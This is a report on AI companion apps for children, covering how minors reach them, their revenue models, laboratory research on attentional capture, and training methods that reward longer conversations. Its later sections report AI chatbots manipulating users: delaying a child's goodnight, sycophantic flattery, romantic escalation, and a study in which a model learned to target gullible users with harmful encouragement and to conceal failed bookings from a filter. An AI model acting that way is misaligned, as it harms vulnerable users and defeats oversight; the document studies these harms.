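# Attention-capturing design and manipulation in AI companions for children

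## What AI companions are and how they reach children

An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use for an ongoing personal relationship. Users type or talk to it, and it replies as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character, in exchanges that can continue for months. Replika, one of the older companion apps, gained half a million downloads in April 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. The market grew much faster once companies could build on large language models, the text-generating software behind ChatGPT. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025.

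Researchers disagree about which products count as AI companions. In a joint study of companions under EU law, SciencesPo's law clinic in Paris (DIGILAW Clinique) and the European consumer organisation BEUC reserve the term for systems that companies market for relationship-like interaction. JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, sees little use in that distinction. It argues in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that the risks come from the language model and the design features around it, whatever the product is called. The wider definition is more useful when the users are children, because a 13-year-old who starts confiding in a homework assistant is using it as a companion, even if its maker never intended that.

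### How a companion works

Suppose a 13-year-old girl tells a character called Mira that she has a maths test on Friday. Her phone sends the message to the company's servers, where software adds it to the end of a much longer text. That text opens with a persona instruction, a description of the character such as "Mira is funny, loyal and a little jealous", followed by facts saved from earlier sessions and the recent conversation. The language model processes the whole text, calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers trained it to do this on vast numbers of books, websites and other texts. JCOTS points out that the output is a product of statistics, and that even the developers cannot know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given message.

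Companies write some personas themselves and let users write others. Nomi, a companion app, has the user describe the character in a series of free-text boxes, while Paradot supplies characters that come with a job, a home city and a list of likes. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. These products also let users adjust the character's personality, attachment style or mood, and their models tend to mirror the user's feelings, for example by replying tenderly to a sad message.

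A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so memory requires a separate system. The company stores past conversations, along with inferences about the user and numerical codes that let software find passages with a similar meaning. When the girl comes back on Friday, the software retrieves the line about the test and adds it to the text that the model receives, and Mira asks how the test went.

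Companion apps add other features to the conversation that the model produces. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted walk-throughs of five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). The researchers played the user themselves, on new accounts, and no child took part. Replika shows the character as an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish, and keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Nomi offers voice calls and generated pictures. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, to an account that the team had registered as male; other accounts may get other messages. Notifications matter because they can bring a child back to start a new conversation, while the model can only prolong one that is already going on.

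### Four routes to minors

The most obvious way children reach AI companions is through dedicated apps such as Character.AI, Replika, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Chai. Character.AI lets people chat with a huge number of characters, many written by other users. In 2025 its terms allowed anyone aged 13 or over to use it, or 16 or over in the European Union, and the company marketed it to the general public. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a study for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes the slogan "AI that feels alive". On November 24, 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, the company began withdrawing open-ended chat from users under 18. Those users kept many other features. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* lists an interactive feed, several other creative features, and Stories, a guided visual adventure with the same characters.

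Character.ai still had 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18, according to a count by state attorneys general that Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and has since found a buyer that plans to keep the platform running. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18, according to the terms in the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court still has to approve the sale.

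App stores also apply their own age labels. Google Play rates Lovey-Dovey, a Japanese app that advertises "exciting romantic chats", as suitable for teens. Claypool calls it the most lucrative companion product of 2025 and describes its target audience as women. A store rating describes an app's content and doesn't set a minimum age for an account, so teenagers browsing the store can still find an app aimed at adult women.

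AI characters are easier to find when they are built into social networks. Snapchat, which accepts users from age 13, puts its My AI chatbot in the same app as messages from friends. Snap offers My AI to its users in general, with some features limited for younger ones, so it reaches teenagers who already use the app. Meta has put companions into Facebook and Instagram, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promoted AI "friends" as an answer for people who feel they have too few friends.

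General assistants reach minors in a similar way. OpenAI's terms set 13 as the minimum age for ChatGPT and require a parent's permission below 18, and the company sells it as a tool for almost any purpose. Yet JCOTS reports that ChatGPT was the favourite by a wide margin among 13- to 17-year-olds in a 2025 British survey about companions. The design of assistants has moved toward companionship. Claypool notes that OpenAI lets users pick a personality such as "Friendly" or "Quirky", and that users protested in August 2025 when the company replaced a model they had grown attached to. xAI went further and gave its assistant, Grok, a companion mode with animated characters for paying subscribers.

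Talking toys are the exception, since their makers do aim at young children. The American company Curio has sold Grem, a plush alien with a microphone and a speaker, for children aged three and up. A language model generates what it says. The age on such a toy is advice to the parent who buys it and sets it up, unlike the minimum age in an app's terms.

Those minimum ages determine who may accept the terms of service, but they are poor evidence of who uses the product, because a common check is a birth date that the user types in. Replika is for adults only, but Italy's data protection authority fined its owner €5 million in May 2025, partly because the company did too little to verify ages. The figure of 2.1 million minors on Character.AI likewise includes only users who gave an age under 18. Some services now use age verification instead of a typed date, and 404 Media reported in 2026 that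 Character.AI had added it.

### What longer use is worth

Companies judge these products mainly by two measures, engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in time, messages or return visits. A boy who sends 200 messages in a night shows high engagement, whether or not the conversations help him. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set period. If 100 children install an app and 40 open it again a month later, its one-month retention is 40%.

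Companies make money from this use through subscriptions, advertising and in-app currency, and the incentives differ more than critics tend to acknowledge. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes a day as for three hours. Subscription revenue depends on renewals, so the company needs users to stay attached from month to month, and it has reason to put features that deepen attachment behind the paywall. In Paradot, Rauh and colleagues got a message that the character was forming memories of the user, clicked to see them, and were shown an offer to upgrade. Replika shows the character in the background of its subscription screens.

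Extra use of an app that shows advertisements earns money directly, because advertisers pay for exposure. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat, so ten short visits bring in more advertising revenue than one long visit.

In-app currency is virtual money that users buy with real money or earn by doing things the app rewards. They can spend it on items such as clothes for the character, or on more and better generated content. All five apps in the walk-through had one. The currency obscures what things cost and leaves users with small unspent balances that give them a reason to return. It also lets a company reward habits with tokens it can create at will. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency for their first visit each day, and Linky and Paradot also give it for turning on notifications. Linky also has a game of chance in which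 users spend currency to draw random cards.

Claypool concludes that companion businesses have a strong incentive to maximise the number of users, the time they spend and the personal information they give away. Character.AI's finances suggest that the point about time needs qualifying. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the chief executive's sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court. Active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service, though the declaration does not make clear whether that figure dates from before or after the company stopped offering minors open-ended chat. In August 2026 the company took in about $2.8 million from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from advertising, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

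Much of Character.ai's financial trouble came from the cost of computing. Every reply takes computing power, so a user who chats for twice as long costs roughly twice as much to serve. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August 2026. That is about $7 million a month, more than its entire revenue in its best month, so the two hours a day that users spent chatting did not bring in enough money to cover that cost.

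Longer use is profitable only when the extra advertisements, purchases and renewals bring in more than the extra replies cost. That condition may be getting easier to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's account of the same declaration, reports computing costs of $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. The company had moved to cheaper processors and to adapting models that other developers release openly. The drop could also reflect fewer replies, so it is weak evidence about the cost of any one conversation. Revenue across the sector is also rising. PYMNTS reports $150 million in mobile revenue for companion apps in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter of 2023.

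A company can also want long sessions even before they bring in much revenue. Character.AI's subscriptions were bringing in only about $0.6 million a month in January 2024, but investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, presumably because of the size and devotion of its audience.

### Design that holds attention

Anthropomorphism and sycophancy can both help a product keep its users. Anthropomorphism means treating a machine as if it had human feelings, thoughts or intentions, or designing it to invite this. Replika, for example, gives its character a diary with entries about the character's day. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. If a girl writes that all her friends secretly hate her, a sycophantic chatbot might tell her that she is right and deserves better.

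A dark pattern is a design that alters choices or information in a way that benefits the designer at the user's expense. A common example is a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. Rauh and colleagues use a definition that applies whatever the designer intended, so outside researchers do not have to prove a motive. They still have to judge how the design affects the user's welfare, which can be hard. For most of the study, two researchers reviewed each app independently. They ended up disagreeing about eight of 100 cases in which a design skewed the user's choices, mostly over when a technique for raising engagement or revenue becomes manipulative or harmful. When they looked for patterns that earlier research had not described, they disagreed about 11 of 89 cases.

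Few of these features are bad in every use. JCOTS observes that follow-up questions can help people learn to use a chatbot and find information they would otherwise have missed, but can also draw them into very long conversations that raise the risk of dependency. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC attribute both the benefit that users perceive and the danger to the likeness to human connection. Mira's question about the maths test might cheer up a girl whom nobody else had asked, but it might also be sent at eleven at night to get her to open the app once more before the day ends.

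## Laboratory experiments on involuntary attention

When a message from Mira lights up a dark bedroom at eleven at night, the girl will probably look at it before she has decided whether to read it. Psychologists call this attentional capture, which occurs when a stimulus that is irrelevant to what a person is doing involuntarily draws their attention. They trace much of it to salience, which is how much a stimulus stands out from its surroundings, so the same screen would be far less salient on a sunny beach.

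In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James distinguished passive attention, which takes no effort, from voluntary attention, which does. Researchers now speak of stimulus-driven and goal-directed attention. James thought that passive attention dominates childhood. He argued that adults have lasting interests that determine what they notice, while children have few, so any strong sensation can make them forget what they were doing.

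James also saw that a stimulus doesn't have to be strong to catch attention. A faint tap on the window gets lost in the general noise, but a person who knows it as a lover's signal will hardly miss it. A phone's faint buzz can work the same way on a child who has learned that it means a message from someone she likes.

### Measuring capture in milliseconds

James relied on observation, but later psychologists measured how much a cue or a distraction changes how quickly people press a key. Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, had 12 college-age volunteers look at the centre of a screen and press a key as soon as a letter appeared on the left or right. Beforehand they saw either a neutral plus sign or an arrow, which pointed to the correct side 80% of the time. They took 266 milliseconds (ms) on average after the plus sign. A correct arrow shortened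 this by 17 ms, to 249 ms, and a wrong one lengthened it by 31 ms, to 297 ms.

People choose to follow an arrow, so those figures describe goal-directed attention. To study involuntary attention, experimenters replace the arrow with a flash at the place it pointed to. Muller (1989) summarises experiments published by Jonides in 1981, in which people could not suppress their response to the flash at will, and memorising something at the same time did not weaken that response. A banner that drops down from the top of a phone while a child is reading is a close everyday equivalent of the flash.

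*Perceptual selectivity for color and form* (Theeuwes, 1992) tested whether an object that doesn't flash can capture attention just by looking different. Eight adults had to find a green circle among green squares and report whether the line inside it was horizontal or vertical. In some blocks of trials, one of the squares was red. The participants knew that the red square was never the answer, but it still slowed them down. The delay in these experiments was about 15 to 25 ms, much shorter than a blink. Another eight adults did 1,728 trials after their practice session, and the red square kept slowing them down.

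When Theeuwes made the two colours almost alike, the odd colour no longer distracted people who were looking for a shape, but an odd shape now distracted people who were looking for a colour. Theeuwes concluded that attention goes first to whatever differs most from its surroundings, regardless of what the person wants.

Folk and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year, using a different task. Participants look for a target in a known colour, such as a red bar. Just before it appears, a coloured cue that does not predict where the target will be appears at one of the possible positions. A red cue draws attention to its position, but a blue one does not. On this account, capture depends on what a person is looking for. A girl hoping for a reply from Mira is in effect already looking for that app's icon and sound, so its notification may capture her attention when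 one from a weather app would not.

A slow response alone also isn't enough to show that an item drew attention to its location. *Selectivity in Attentional Capture by Featural Singletons*, a paper on Folk's side of the dispute, showed that an irrelevant odd item can slow people down without drawing their attention to where it is. Some of the delay may reflect a more general disturbance.

### The dispute over suppression

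The signal suppression hypothesis is a later attempt to reconcile the two camps. *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors* explains that, under this hypothesis, a salient object automatically produces a signal that will attract attention unless the brain suppresses it first. The best-known evidence comes from a 2015 study by Gaspelin, Leonard and Luck. Participants searched for a particular shape, and on 30% of trials letters briefly appeared inside all the objects. They reported fewer letters from the oddly coloured object than from the other non-target objects. If the odd colour had merely failed to attract attention, they should have reported about as many letters from it as from the others.

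*The Attentional Capture Debate* (Theeuwes, 2023) offers a simpler explanation, though Theeuwes is a party to the dispute. Most of the suppression experiments used only a few objects, or objects of many different shapes, which made the target hard to spot. People had to check the objects one by one or in small groups, and since they knew the target was never red, they skipped the red distractor. In one such experiment they took 926 ms with the distractor present and 936 ms without it, as expected if they had one fewer object to check.

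Wang and Theeuwes repeated the letter test with displays of four and ten objects. People again reported fewer letters from the odd object when there were four objects, but they reported more when there were ten, which indicates capture. Theeuwes also cites an experiment with even larger displays, where the target was easy to spot and the distractor slowed people by about 65 to 80 ms.

Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer (2025), in *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression*, still describe a "vigorous debate" about involuntary attention, even though leading researchers on opposing sides published a joint review in 2021. Most of the remaining disagreement is about mechanism. *Rapid inversion of singleton distractor representations underlies learned attentional suppression* describes how repeated exposure can turn a distractor's interference into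 a small benefit, and lists several explanations besides suppression: people may ignore the object, give less weight to its colour, or reject it very quickly.

Hardly anyone now argues that salient objects always capture attention. *Within-trial and across-trial distractor rejection mechanisms* cites evidence that distractors interfere less after practice and when they are common. *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* notes that an odd colour seems to capture attention only when people are looking for anything unusual, rather than for one particular thing. If that holds outside the laboratory, a red badge on an app icon should distract a bored child flicking through her phone more easily than a child looking for one specific photograph.

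### Faces, names, sounds and rewards

Many companion apps show a face, and people look at faces a great deal. Amso, Haas and Markant (2014), in *An Eye Tracking Investigation of Developmental Change in Bottom-up Attention Orienting*, tracked the eyes of 218 people aged 4 months to 24 years as they looked at photographs of everyday scenes. Within the first second, they looked at 71% of the faces that were also the most salient thing in the picture, and at 66% of the faces that were not. The difference was not reliable in babies under one. Making a face stand out therefore added little to how often people looked at it. The participants had no other task, so the study measured what people like to look at, not what distracts them from a task.

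A character at the edge of the screen can distract people from a task. Manini, Botta and colleagues (2021), in *Attentional Capture From Inside vs. Outside the Attentional Focus*, had adults search for a letter while a cartoon character sometimes appeared outside the search area. When it did, they were about 9 to 22 ms slower on average. Replika's figure also moves, and sudden motion is salient. But Nair, Ma and Abrams (2026), in *Avoidance of capture by motion onset*, found that sudden motion disturbed people only in a task like the one Theeuwes had used. It had no effect when they were searching for a shape specified in advance. An animated face is probably much better at catching an idle child's eye than at interrupting a child who is busy with something specific.

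The evidence on whether a person's own name captures attention is mixed. *Creating a network of importance* (Schäfer, Wentura and Frings, 2020) cites research in which people found it harder to keep their attention away from their own name than from a neutral one. In the paper's own experiment, 89 students named the colour in which a word appeared. Negative words such as "murder" and "war" slowed them to 602 ms, compared with 592 to 594 ms for neutral words. Words about the self did not slow them (592 ms), but these were pronouns such as "I" and "my", which everybody uses all day, so a name might still have had an effect.

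Schäfer and colleagues argue that relevance to the self mainly helps people connect things in memory. If they are right, a notification that begins with the girl's name may do more to link the character to her idea of herself than to get her attention. The experiment did not include children or conversations with a companion.

Sounds are easier to study in children, because the experimenter can play them while the child watches a film. *The impact of novelty and emotion on attention-related neuronal and pupil responses* (Bonmassar, Widmann and Wetzel, 2020) showed a silent cartoon to 32 children aged 7 to 10 and 32 adults, who were told to ignore the sounds. Four out of five sounds were the same tone. The rest were unexpected noises, either neutral (such as clinking coins) or upsetting (such as a siren or a crying baby). The upsetting noises affected brain activity and pupil size more than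 the neutral ones did, and children and adults processed the emotional content in similar ways.

The experiment gave the children no task that a sound could slow down, so it did not measure delays in milliseconds. It also compared unpleasant sounds, such as a siren, with neutral ones, such as coins. A companion's ordinary chime is more like the coins than the siren, and an affectionate voice on a call is unlike either.

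Rewards can make even an inconspicuous object distracting. In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) first paid adults for finding circles in certain colours. The same people then searched for a shape that differed from the rest, and colour was irrelevant and earned them nothing. Objects in the previously rewarded colours still slowed them down, although they did not stand out. In *Value-driven attentional capture in adolescence*, Roper, Vecera and Vaidya (2014) ran a similar experiment with adolescents and adults. Both groups showed the effect at first, but it lasted longer in the adolescents after the rewards had stopped.

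This may be the most relevant laboratory result for companion apps, because their users learn to connect cues with rewards every day. An icon or chime that has often come with free currency or a tender message could keep drawing a teenager's eyes after the rewards stop. Linky's random card draws also vary the prize each time, but neither experiment compared random rewards with regular ones, so they can't show that such draws train attention better than a fixed daily bonus.

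### How children differ from adults

On average, James was right about children. *Attentional Deficits Following Preterm Birth* (Kollndorfer, Hörle and Fischmeister, 2025) reports that typically developing preschoolers usually take in more than a task requires because they fail to filter out irrelevant information. They get better at resisting distraction through middle childhood and into adolescence. *Development of control of attention from different perspectives* (Wetzel, 2014) links this improvement to the maturing of the prefrontal cortex, which helps control behaviour.

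Individual experiments fit that trend less closely. *The development of attentional control mechanisms in multisensory environments* (Turoman, Tivadar and colleagues, 2021) adapted Folk's task into a treasure hunt for a pirate captain and compared 28 children aged about 5, 38 aged about 7 (mean 6 years 10 months), 26 aged about 9, and 39 adults. Players looked for a diamond of one colour after seeing a cue in the same colour or a different one. By the age of about 7, what captured children's attention depended on what they were looking for, as it did for adults.

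On half the trials, a tone accompanied the cue. Turoman and colleagues found no sign in the children's responses that the tone made the cue more distracting, although earlier work had found that sound strengthens visual distraction in adults. The 9-year-olds' brain activity did differ between cues with and without sound, in a pattern like that of adults, so these children did register the tone.

The sample probably makes the youngest children's control look better than it is. The analysis excluded 18 children who could not start the task or did no better than chance, including 11 of the 41 in the youngest group. Those who remained in that group presumably had better control. The result for the 7-year-olds is more reliable, because only six of 46 were excluded for these reasons.

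Nussenbaum, Scerif and Nobre (2018), in *Differential Effects of Salient Visual Events on Memory‐Guided Attention*, found that memory guided children's attention more than adults', the opposite of what they had expected. In one experiment, 27 children aged 7 to 12 and 30 adults learned where a star was hidden in each of 88 scenes. When they saw the scenes again, a red box flashed and they had to identify a small shape. The flash helped both groups when it appeared where the shape did, but only the children were also faster when the shape appeared where the star had been. Memory also had a larger effect on the children in another experiment without flashes, with 27 children and 28 adults.

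Learning, as well as flashing stimuli, therefore directed these children's attention, and learning affected them more strongly than it did adults. A companion app gives a child many chances to learn where and when something pleasant will appear. Wetzel reports another exception to the general trend, a study by Ruhnau and colleagues in which unexpected sounds distracted 9- and 10-year-olds about as much as adults, although the children's brain responses were delayed or differently distributed.

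The general claim that children have weaker control therefore can't be used to predict the effect of any particular feature. The children's ages also limit how widely the results apply. Most were between 4 and 12, which suits a talking toy like Grem, but Character.AI's terms allowed users from age 13. There is less evidence on teenagers, and the study of rewards is the most useful exception.

### Experiments with phone notifications

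In *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification*, Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015) studied distraction using real phones instead of odd-coloured squares. Students did a monotonous task that demanded constant attention, while the researchers sent calls or texts to some of their phones. The alerts made those students perform worse even though they did not pick up their phones. The researchers suggested that an alert prompts thoughts about who is calling and why, and that these thoughts outlast the sound. That would make a notification more disruptive than a red square, which gives people nothing to wonder about.

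In *"Silence Your Phones"*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) studied a longer period. They asked 221 students and other young adults to keep their alerts on and their phones within reach for one week, and to silence them and put them away for another. People reported more inattention in the week with alerts, but they knew which week they were in, and this may have affected their answers. Neither experiment involved children or messages from a companion. A text from a friend may mean somebody needs an answer, and it is an open question how far a 13-year-old feels the same about a text from Mira.

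Sending more notifications may also make them less effective at capturing attention. *Novel tests of capture by irrelevant abrupt onsets* reports that sudden events irrelevant to a person's goal seem to capture attention only when they are fairly rare, because people quickly get used to them. Linky sent its testers dozens of messages a day, so the flashes and buzzes alone would soon lose much of their effect. The messages could still draw some attention if the child has learned that one is sometimes worth reading, as with James's tap on the window.

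### From a glance to an hour

These effects are tiny compared with the roughly two hours a day, or 7,200 seconds, that Character.AI's active users averaged. If an app sent a girl 50 notifications a day and each held her attention for a full second, far longer than any delay in the search experiments, they would take up less than a minute of her day. Capture can explain why she looked at the phone and perhaps why she opened the app, but it doesn't explain why she is still talking an hour later.

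The definition of capture also supports this conclusion, because it covers only stimuli that are irrelevant to what a person is doing. Once the girl is chatting with Mira, reading Mira's replies is part of what she is doing, so her mother calling her to dinner fits the definition better than the replies do.

James claimed that nobody can sustain voluntary attention for more than a few seconds at a time. He described longer concentration as a series of small efforts to return to the subject, although an interesting subject can hold attention without effort for a while if it keeps changing. A still picture of Mira would bore the girl within a minute, but a conversation brings something new with every reply, and much of it is about the girl herself. James also advised teachers to present each new fact as the answer to a question already in the pupil's mind. A character who breaks off halfway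 through a secret similarly raises a question before answering it. Researchers have since tested curiosity as one reason companion users stay.

This account rests mostly on introspection, and the reaction-time experiments don't test it. It also applies equally to a good book or a long phone call with a friend, so by itself it gives no reason to think that an hour with an AI companion is harmful or that the designer has manipulated anyone.

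An explanation of repeated long sessions also needs to include other processes. One is learning over days and weeks. If opening the app has often brought relief or pleasure, a child may start to open it out of habit, and may even keep wanting to use it when she no longer enjoys it much. Another is how she understands the relationship. She may stay because she feels that Mira cares about her, because leaving seems rude, or because she has nobody else to talk to that evening.

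The last is the ability to stop. Wetzel describes an experiment by Schel and Crone in which people aged 6 to 25 had to press a key for some pictures and hold back for others. Participants were steadily better at holding back with age. Emotions affected performance more when they were relevant to the task, particularly in young children. In a conversation with a companion, the emotion is part of what the child has to break off, so stopping should be harder for her than for an adult. But holding back a key press takes about a second, while ending a conversation means giving up something pleasant for something like homework or sleep. To find out what keeps a child in a conversation, researchers would have to vary the conversation itself and record when she leaves.

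## How developers train companions to prolong conversations

Companion companies already run A/B tests, in which they give a randomly chosen group of users a new version of the chatbot, leave another group on the old one, and compare how long people chat and how many come back. Developers can also use records of who kept typing and who left to train the next version to keep users engaged.

Chai Research, the company behind the Chai companion app, published an unusually complete account of how it trains chatbots to prolong conversations. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that social chatbots should be optimised above all to be engaging and entertaining. Their models are long obsolete, but later systems build on the same idea. They tested the models on ordinary users of the app, but the paper does not give the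 users' ages, so it does not show whether minors reacted differently from adults.

### Chai's method, step by step

Chai ultimately wanted to raise 30-day retention, counted from a user's first conversation. Measuring that takes a month for every new version. The developers therefore used a quicker stand-in, mean conversation length (MCL), which is the average number of messages that users send per session:

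MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|) / n

Here n is the number of sessions, and |C₁| is the number of messages the user sent in the first session. For example, three hypothetical sessions of 3, 5 and 40 messages have a mean length of 48 / 3 = 16, although two of the three users left almost at once.

To train a chatbot toward longer sessions, developers need examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so Chai took its labels from what users did. A reply was labeled 1 (engaging) if the user wrote back and 0 if it was the last reply in the conversation. A variant that gave a 0 to the last two replies worked better. Chai also tried labels based on star ratings and on the button that regenerates a reply, assuming that people press it when a reply disappoints them. The dataset contained 50 million partial conversations, each with a record of what the user did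 next.

Chai used these labels to train a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that takes the recent conversation and a possible reply and estimates the probability that the reply would be labeled 1. When a user sends a message, the main model writes four replies, the reward model scores them, and the software sends the one with the highest score. This process doesn't change the main model, which Chai had trained on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

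Suppose Mira runs on this system, and the girl has just typed that she is going to bed. The replies and scores below are invented.

| Possible reply | Estimated chance that she writes back |
|---|---|
| "Night! Good luck on Friday." | 0.22 |
| "Sleep well." | 0.15 |
| "Already? I was about to tell you something." | 0.71 |
| "OK. Have you packed your calculator?" | 0.58 |

The software sends the third reply, and the girl stays up a little longer, although nobody wrote an instruction to delay her. The labels alone can produce this behavior because the last reply in every conversation gets a 0. A kind good night that lets a child go to sleep is therefore labeled a failure in the training data, while a reply that gets one more message from her is labeled a success. Irvine and colleagues did not examine how their chatbot answered goodbyes, but researchers who later audited companion apps, including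 Chai's, did.

### What Chai's tests found

Irvine and colleagues tested the method on groups of 10,000 new daily users and report that it lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. However, the largest increase in length in their detailed results is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a different main model. The retention figure is relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise still have been chatting on day 30, a 30% increase makes that 13.

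One 30-day test compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in retention. A reward model that predicted which users would press the regenerate button hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points each, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Session length is therefore a poor guide to retention, even for a company that cares only about keeping its customers.

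The averages also exclude the longest conversations. On October 25, 2022, half of the roughly 531,000 conversations on the platform had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few conversations of that size would distort any average, so Irvine and colleagues counted only those of up to 100 messages. That cutoff is sensible, but it means their length figures don't show whether the reward model made very long conversations more common, and those are the most likely to make a child lose a night's sleep.

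Chai could have prolonged conversations further by choosing among 16 replies instead of four. This lengthened them by another 13.6%, but every extra reply takes computing power to generate. Speed also matters, as conversations became 3% shorter when the developers added a one-second delay.

### Later training at Meta and MiniMax

Larger companies have since gone beyond choosing among finished replies and use reinforcement learning to adjust the main model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of social chatbots for Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Developers refined them with data from real users and reward models that estimate engagement.

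The developers ran seven-day A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025, and seven of the eight new models raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in "breadth" and 19.4% in "depth", which presumably mean how many people chat and how much each of them chats. The models also followed instructions better (84.8% of the time, up from 59.2%), so some of the extra use may reflect a better product. Seven-day tests can't show whether people were still glad of the extra use a month later.

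MiniMax is the Chinese company behind Talkie and its domestic version, Xingye. Its *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that until mid-2024 the company judged new models mainly by A/B tests of how long users stayed with the app, how long they chatted and how many turns they took. It now has a large team of annotators use the product as stand-ins for customers, and trains on their behaviour. The company found that training directly on raw signals such as session length or likes pushed models toward extreme, low-quality patterns, including clickbait. The developers therefore filter the signals, discard poor-quality conversations, and stop training when the replies start to become too similar.

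Those safeguards protect the quality of the writing but do little about overuse. MiniMax regards session duration as a reliable predictor of satisfaction, and its automatic test of role-play quality marks down replies without "hooks" that invite an answer. The company also counts it as a logical error when characters say goodbye, walk apart and then keep talking. Its own model instead skips ahead in time, with a line such as "Three hours later...", and continues the story. That is good storytelling, but a teenager who wrote the goodbye to stop for the night might get a new scene instead.

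Advertising brings in most of the revenue from MiniMax's apps Talkie and Xingye. According to the company's Hong Kong stock-market listing document, the apps averaged 20.1 million monthly users of all ages in the first nine months of 2025, and 1.39 million people paid at least once. Advertising accounted for $11.2 million of the apps' $18.8 million in revenue, or about 56 cents per monthly user. The key operating data in the document's summary cover users, paying users and spending, but not minutes per user.

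### Flattery and clinging that nobody wrote

Sycophancy can arise in much the same way when the reward is approval instead of time. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

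The A/B test did not reveal the model's sycophancy because the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release and relied on the users' response. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Controlled experiments have since found that short-term ratings can overstate a chatbot's lasting appeal.

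Training on user feedback can also teach a chatbot to end conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that developers trained to earn "love" reactions. The share of its messages that said "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to leave a "love" at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes by answering "Bye!" to every message. Chai's labels would have the opposite effect because they penalize the last message in a conversation. In both cases, users' habits affect what the model learns, whether or not developers have noticed those habits.

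*What you reward is what you learn* (2026) shows that the speaking style of a talking robot in a public place also depended on what its developers rewarded. When they rewarded high user ratings, the robot settled on a normal speaking pace. When they rewarded a clean end to the conversation, it spoke at a normal pace and was also concise. When they rewarded conversations of at least two turns, it came to favour two odd styles, slow and brief or fast and detailed.

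A companion rewarded for long conversations could also learn to be romantic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to go on longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are only correlations, and people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and turn romantic. But a reward model also works from correlations, so if declarations of love tend to come before more messages, it can learn to score them highly, whatever the cause.

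A model can learn to identify the users who are most susceptible to manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained model on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from context and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

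Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between that model and the original. Adding ordinary safety data to the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it backfired when the chatbot's task was booking tickets. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

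All the users in these experiments were simulated. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and when Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and did not make the model noticeably more harmful. The experiments show that targeting can emerge from ratings without anyone designing it, which matters for the later question of whether manipulation requires intent. They don't show that any companion on the market has done this to children. But an app that stores a girl's age, her school and the evenings when she felt worst has far better cues for targeting than the simulated users gave.

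### Does a long conversation mean a good one?

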